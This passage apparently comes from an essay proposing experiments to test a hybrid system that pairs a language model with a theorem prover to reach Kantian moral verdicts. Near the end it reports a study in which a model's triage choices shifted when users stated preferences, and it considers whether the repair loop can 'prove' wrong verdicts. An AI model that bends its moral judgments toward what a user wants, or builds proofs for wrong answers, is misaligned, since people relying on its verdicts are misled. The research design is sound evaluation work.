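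One experiment would have a person take over one step at a time, first writing the maxim, then supplying the facts, while the machine does the rest. The people should not know what verdict the system reached. If the errors in the four-step example are independent, making any one step perfect raises the share of fully correct runs from 66% to 73%. If most errors start with a misreading of the message, a good human-written maxim will help much more than human-written facts or formulas. The sceptic thinks the hybrid moves the hard judgments into the maxim and the facts, and so should expect nearly all of the improvement to come from having people write those.

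Comparing the prover with the language model would measure what the prover contributes. The model would receive the same maxim and premises in English and decide whether the act would still achieve its purpose. Logicians would then examine each case where the two disagree and determine what follows from the premises. Strong models may rarely disagree with the prover, so the experiment would need many cases. At a 5% disagreement rate, 1,000 cases would yield only 50 disagreements. If the two hardly ever disagree, the prover's main contribution is a record that people can check.

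The instructions must stay the same in every condition, because a model might change its verdict just because the prompt includes the word "ethical" in one condition and not in another. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave 12 models moral dilemmas with two original options and two alternatives. All 12 chose the alternatives more often when the prompt mentioned resolving the conflict than when it used neutral wording.

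To test whether similar cases get similar verdicts, researchers could reword each message without changing its moral content, and have people check the rewordings as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did. They could then compare how often the verdict changes in the hybrid and in the language model alone, and record whether the maxim, the facts or the formulas changed first. They should also include edits that ought to change the verdict, such as having the student tell the truth about her childcare. Without these, a system that permitted everything would get a perfect score for consistency. Moving the judgments has made verdicts more consistent if the hybrid changes its verdict less often than the model alone does on the rewordings, and just as often on the edits that ought to change it.

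The experiment most likely to expose a weakness in a hybrid is to run the repair loop twice on each case, once with the right verdict as its target and once with the wrong one, and see whether it can prove both. Quan and colleagues' loop could prove about 79% of the human annotators' labels. Suppose a language model's first verdict is right 80% of the time, and the loop can prove 79% of its right verdicts. If the loop can also prove 79% of the wrong ones, a verdict with a proof is still right only 80% of the time, so the proof adds no evidence. If it can prove only 20% of the wrong ones, a verdict with a proof is right about 94% of the time.

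This experiment also needs runs with no target, because pushing a model towards an answer can backfire. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes a medical triage task in which GPT-5.2 chose to save the younger group 57% of the time. When the user said they preferred to save the young, that share rose to between 79% and 94%, depending on the wording. It also rose, to between 63% and 78%, when the user said they preferred to save the old. A researcher who compared only the runs with stated preferences would conclude that the model leaned towards whatever the user wanted.

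Finally, Kant scholars could rate extracted maxims without seeing the verdicts. Each scholar would read a message and several maxims in random order: one from a language model, one from another scholar, one from someone without philosophical training and one that the researchers had tailored. The scholars would not know who wrote which. They would rate how well each maxim captures what the person seems to intend. They would separately rate whether it leaves out anything that raises a moral question, since even a maxim that captures the intention can do so.

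The scholars' agreement with one another matters as much as their ratings. Researchers should measure it separately on difficult cases, because easy ones can hide a lack of agreement. In Madur's study, the five models agreed well over all 100 scenarios, but on the 21 where at least one model dissented, their agreement without reasoning was close to chance. (Some of this drop is built in, since Madur picked out those scenarios for their disagreement.)

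If scholars agree with one another and rate the language model's maxims as highly as their colleagues', the model can perform much of the task that Kantians assign to judgment. If they agree but rate its maxims lower, the hybrid can't reliably supply the maxim that the test needs as input. If the scholars disagree with one another, there is no settled standard for extracting the right maxim, and a hybrid would be most useful for showing how the verdict changes from one reasonable maxim to the next.
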